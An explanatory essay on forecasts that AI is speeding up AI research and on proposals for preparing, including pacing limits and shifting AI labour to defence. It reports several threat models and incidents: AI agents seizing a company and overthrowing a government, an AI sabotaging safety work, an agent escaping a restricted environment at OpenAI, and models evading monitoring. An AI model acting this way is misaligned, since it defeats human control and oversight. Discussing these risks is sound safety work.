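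Cotra argued that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If the two had contributed equally, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra used a range of two to three. Because labour is only half of the input to algorithmic research in her model, she squared those numbers, which gave a four- to ninefold increase in labour. She then raised the estimate to about tenfold because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

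Olle Häggström's *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026) quotes the next step in the argument. About a year's worth of progress took AI from having a modest effect on research to doubling the pace of research. At the new pace, another year's worth takes six months. If that doubles the pace again, the next year's worth takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. However many of these steps there are, they add up to less than a year. By this reasoning, the ten years of progress in the earlier example would take just under a year, compared with five years at a constant doubled pace. Cotra called the extrapolation naive and expected progress to hit a ceiling eventually, but thought the ceiling was very far away.

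The AI Futures Project also brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That put the acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario in which takeoff happens in 2027. All the authors now thought that in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, a company would probably have AI researchers good enough to replace its human ones. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

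These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. That comparison covered a wider set of measures, so it does not contradict the new one. But they named METR's report as their main reason for changing their minds, so their forecast adds little independent support for the report.

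Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepted that AI would probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. A small rise in AI ability had recently produced a large rise in research labour, which had sped up progress without running into a shortage of computing power. That shortage could still come later, and some algorithms may work only on larger training runs. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expected full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thought was already more than people could handle. At that pace, ten years of progress would take about three to five years. Whether the period lasts one year or five therefore depends heavily on whether progress keeps accelerating.

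### Other explanations for the speed-up

The acceleration at Anthropic may have a simpler cause. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced "reasoning" models trained to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited AI coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models had no such speed-up until late 2025, so it may have reached the same improvement a year later. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, and METR thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the *current* speed are among the redacted evidence.

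OpenAI's data raise a similar problem. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed the help that publishing the data gave to competitors (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and a third colleague (2026), showed that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding four years.

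The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thought a backlog could explain most of the jump. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. Loss is also an imperfect measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

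More data could separate these explanations. A backlog would run out, and a new training method would give one lasting increase in speed, while AI that speeds up its own improvement should make the curve keep steepening. But in Cotra's extrapolation the next doubling takes only six months, so waiting for a clear answer could use up much of the period. Measurement is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of their METR update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

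### Whether it has begun

Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, named his newsletter "Crunch Time for Humanity" in November 2025. A year later, after METR's report, he wrote that crunch time was now "more than ever" and called for emergency brakes almost immediately. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, who put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

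Christiano, too, now considers a very short period plausible. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports a podcast interview in which Christiano described AI agents seizing control of the company that built them, spreading across the internet and overthrowing the US government. Christiano thought this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months unless people acted quickly, but stressed that the timing was highly uncertain. Explosive growth after such a takeover would be a fast takeoff by his 2018 definition, because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

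By Cotra's definition, METR's finding suggests that crunch time has started, since AI appears to be greatly speeding up AI research while people still control it. But the period may have no clear beginning. A reply to the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* said that things grow steadily more crunch-like. Respondents in METR's survey also described a gradual increase in the speedup, from 1.3 times in 2025 to 2 times in 2026 and an expected 2.5 times in 2027. On this view, a threshold such as "twice as fast" is useful as an agreed signal to act, but nothing special happens when AI crosses it.

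Cotra had named Arvind Narayanan as a sceptic whose change of mind would carry weight, but he has not come to expect a sudden break. In November 2026 he, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani argued that AI will keep improving quickly, but that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly it has effects. They took the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. If they are right, society has more time to deal with harms that arise as people adopt AI. Slow adoption would give less protection against the takeover Christiano described, because that starts inside an AI company, where AI is already doing much of the work.

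## What people propose to prepare beforehand

Whether crunch time lasts one year or five, it will be too short for some kinds of work, such as negotiating a treaty or building factories. There may still be time for research, because AI might do more of it in a few months than people could in decades. Anyone preparing therefore has to decide which work to finish beforehand and which to leave until then.

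### Research to do now and research to leave

In an EA Forum post, researchers at Forethought, which published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, proposed a "just-in-time" approach to strategy research. This research tries to work out how AI will develop and what people should do about it. There are far more open questions than researchers have time for, and AI should eventually do much more of this work than people can. Research done today may therefore be worth very little, unless someone needs it before then or it helps AI take over the work sooner.

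They define the early period as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's. They roughly guess that this will take five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Until then, they would study questions such as which checks and balances will fail as AI takes on more of society's work, and whether AI could seize power before it becomes superintelligent. They would mostly put off designing laws for living alongside superintelligence and rules for dividing up galaxies, but would do a quick first pass on those topics in case they are wrong about what can wait.

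One commenter thought this relied too much on knowing which topics AI would get to in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do over 100 times as much work on a topic as people can do now, and a 50% chance that it will add almost nothing. An hour of work today keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so on average it is worth about half as much. If the chance of the first case is 90%, the hour is worth about a tenth as much. Halving the value often won't change what someone should work on, because one topic can easily be more than twice as good a use of their time as another.

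The commenter also calculated how a whole field should divide its effort if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same value. Under that assumption, topics that AI may make redundant should still get much more than a quick first pass. If a topic that AI will never help with gets 100 hours, an equally important topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get 50, and one with a 90% chance should get 10.

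The Forethought researchers accepted the mathematics but asked how much influence people would have if AI's help does not arrive, which could be more or less than if it does. They also thought it was not so hard to be 90% sure that the help would arrive. They suggested that people living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be able to think much harder about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. The commenter still thought the help could come too late, for example because outsiders might not have access to the best AI, or because AI might become good at engineering long before it became good at philosophy.

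The case for waiting is also weaker for work that takes more than thinking. Another commenter gave the example of monitoring for new diseases, which somebody has to set up well before an outbreak.

### Whether human expertise multiplies AI's work

Working on a question now might also teach people what a good answer looks like, so they can hand the question to AI later. How much this helps depends on how human and AI research combine. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel compares two simplified models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, whether people or AI do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge AI's research as a professor supervises graduate students, and the more they understand, the more they get out of it.

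Suppose people contribute 10 units of work and AI contributes 1,000. If the contributions add, the total is 1,010, and doubling the human contribution raises it by about 1%. If they multiply, the total is 10,000, and doubling the human contribution doubles it. Research done now is therefore one of the best ways to prepare if the contributions multiply, but it hardly matters if they add.

A reader replied that human supervision would not hold research back for long, and that a bigger obstacle would be people's inability to use the most powerful AI safely at all. The reader therefore preferred to work on scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems that people cannot easily check unaided, and said progress on this would help with every other topic too.

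Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that anyone could measure such progress, because experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 0.0001% to 99%. The reader answered that a company could just ask its safety team which of two plans for using a model worried it more. But the team's judgement would depend on how well it understood AI, which is an argument for doing some of the basic research now.

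The two models may apply at different times. While people can still spot errors that AI misses, their knowledge multiplies what AI produces. Once AI judges research better than they do, more human knowledge adds little. The reader's own list of work to do before crunch time went beyond oversight. It included problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as policy and very conceptual questions, and problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones AI can work on.

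### What cannot wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that preparations other than alignment matter too, because some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and some chances to solve later problems will have gone by then. This answers the possible objection that only alignment matters, since a misaligned superintelligence will take over regardless of other preparations, and an aligned one can solve the remaining problems.

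For example, a group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. People could not rely on a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control that superintelligence.

Other opportunities close because institutions are slow. Political terms last for years, so the leaders who face crunch time may have taken office before anyone expected it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of the past century compressed into ten years. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but they would not make people think any faster.

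Machine learning researchers also have influence that they will lose once AI can do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the researchers form a union soon and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, so they might agree in advance to share. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make the deal. But the winner might be powerful enough to break an earlier promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a binding agreement is possible "in principle".

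They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences, because they think both will probably come late. They would still like a few people to build expertise in these areas.

### Training people

Tyre's 2021 list dealt with the people who would do the decisive work. He wanted alignment researchers to have positions close to the leading AI developers, so that their ideas could be used in real systems. He also wanted them to have already studied the fields they would need and developed good research methods. He expected their work to shift from abstract theory towards quick experiments on powerful systems, and suggested that they try to forecast what this would look like and practise it.

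Much of the list concerned everyday working habits. Tyre suggested that researchers spend a week or a month each year trying to be as productive as possible, whatever that required. He thought he might get more done if he paid someone to always be nearby to talk through problems, which would be too expensive in normal times but worth it during crunch time. He also wanted researchers to test how much rest made them most productive, because he expected many to overwork when the stakes were highest. New AI tools might appear every month or faster, so researchers should learn to pick them up quickly.

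Finally, people would need to face a frightening situation without denial, frenzy or despair. Tyre did not know how to train this and asked readers for ideas. He had not tested most of his suggestions, but habits such as resting well and learning new tools would be useful even if crunch time never came.

Kokotajlo responded by proposing rehearsals. At AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he and his colleagues had discussed "fire drills" lasting a day or a week. They might pretend that the AI company DeepMind had just announced a system that could pass for a person in conversation, that journalists wanted interviews, and that there was an emergency meeting at five o'clock. He also suggested "snap drills", in which people would suddenly try to achieve two months' goals in a week. He said the group had never got around to running a fire drill.

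Another commenter imagined people who would do other work until someone declared crunch time, then switch to alignment. That raised the question of who would declare it and on what grounds. One reader warned that unless people settled this in advance, they could use up much of the available time arguing about whether to start. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. But people disputed Anthropic's threshold even though it was a number, so somebody would also need the authority to decide.

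### Moving AI labour to defence

Cotra's main proposal is to move as much AI labour as possible from AI research to protecting society once crunch time starts. Besides working on alignment, AI could fix software flaws before attackers find them, speed up defences against new diseases, and help rival groups find compromises. She told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to rely increasingly on AI for their safety work.

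She thinks the most likely reason for this plan to fail is that the companies will not carry it out. They had made no commitments about how much AI labour would go to safety, and competition would put them under enormous pressure to keep improving their models. A company with AI equivalent to 100,000 very able people might assign only 100 of them to safety, which could be more than its human safety staff but only 0.1% of the total.

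Wiblin suggested that governments could require companies to use half their computing power for safety, or that companies could agree to do so by contract. Cotra thought such a contract would probably break competition law. Legislation would have to define safety research, and governments lacked inspectors with enough technical knowledge to enforce it.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to solve part of this problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* by defining the work that a limit should restrict. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies disguise work that makes AI more capable. Restricting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would leave no computing power for safety research.

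Cotra would prefer companies to steadily raise the share of AI labour that goes to safety as AI improves, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes. She also wants them to report the share, so that outsiders could see whether a company was falling behind its own schedule before crunch time arrived.

The plan is compatible with slowing down. Cotra sees a range of options between using nearly all AI labour to improve AI and using none of it that way, and moving labour to defence also gives people something useful to do during a pause. If progress from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI would take one year by default, she would want to stretch it to ten or twenty years. But she would rather move forward slowly throughout than stop for ten years and then jump suddenly.

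If people asked AI to help make AI safe, an AI that wanted power would have a reason to sabotage the work. Cotra agrees that this is a huge obstacle, and points out that the same AI would have a reason to sabotage disease defences or anything else that made a takeover harder. In her plan, which does not assume the AI can be trusted at the start, people would limit what it could do, check its work and study how it reasons until they felt able to rely on the results. Too much checking would slow everything down, but the AI could get a chance to take over if people checked too little.

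She is fairly optimistic that this would work for early systems not yet far beyond human ability. If it failed, people would have to solve the problems without AI's help, and she hopes publicity about the failure would lead governments to slow AI down.

### Money and slow groundwork

Charities and other outside groups would need to buy AI labour. At the time of the interview, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid people's salaries. Cotra thought that within a few years most of it might pay for AI instead, and she and Wiblin discussed spending billions of dollars very quickly once crunch time began. Open Philanthropy was not set up for this, since a junior employee usually proposed a grant, which then went through up to four layers of approval. Cotra thought a billion-dollar decision might need a different process. In the meantime, she wanted Open Philanthropy to track how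 much of its spending went to AI and whether that share was rising fast enough.

AI might also become very expensive just when funders most needed it, because companies would want the computing power for their own research. A funder could protect itself by buying shares in chip makers such as Nvidia, since those shares would probably rise if computing power became scarce. It could also buy chips and rent them out until it needed them.

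Neither would help if the leading company refused to sell access to its best models. Cotra expected competition to keep good models on sale at the start of crunch time, but a company that pulled far ahead later might keep its best AI to itself.

More money and AI labour cannot speed up everything. Stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment takes a long time, so Cotra wants people to start early. AI could help design an agreement between the United States and China, but officials would probably still need to meet and decide whether they could accept it. Cotra thinks an idea such as a treaty to slow AI needs years to become familiar enough for leaders to consider. Theoretical work may also involve steps that have to be done one after another, however many AIs work on it.

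Governments also need to remove rules that make it hard for their staff to use AI. Otherwise, Cotra warned, companies would have fast cars while their regulators had "horses and buggies". MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar recommendation and suggest training civil servants now so they are used to working with AI when it matters.

### Agreed limits on AI

By late 2026, leading AI companies were proposing ways to slow down. In *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

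Altman and Brockman suggested measuring AI's ability by perplexity, another way of expressing the pretraining loss that Pachocki had published. The first limit on that ability would depend on whether people could still monitor what AI was doing. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. After an AI agent broke out of a restricted environment at OpenAI in September, the company paused training and testing its strongest models, and said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not.

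Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simple version of this limit, in which companies would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They thought it would be good, but less good than other proposals, partly because companies could cheat. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text and so raise its perplexity.

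Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and offered to collaborate, but gave examples in which loss was a poor measure of a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

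Kaplan also expected companies to respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thought could make AI more likely to act against people's intentions. Anthropic had evidence that faulty training tasks had contributed to some recent incidents. He wanted any limit to account for a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

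Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would go further. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposal's principles, which include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations voluntarily. They could check whether the company kept to a limit, but without a law they would depend on its cooperation, and Anthropic has already dropped one of the checks planned for METR's assessment.
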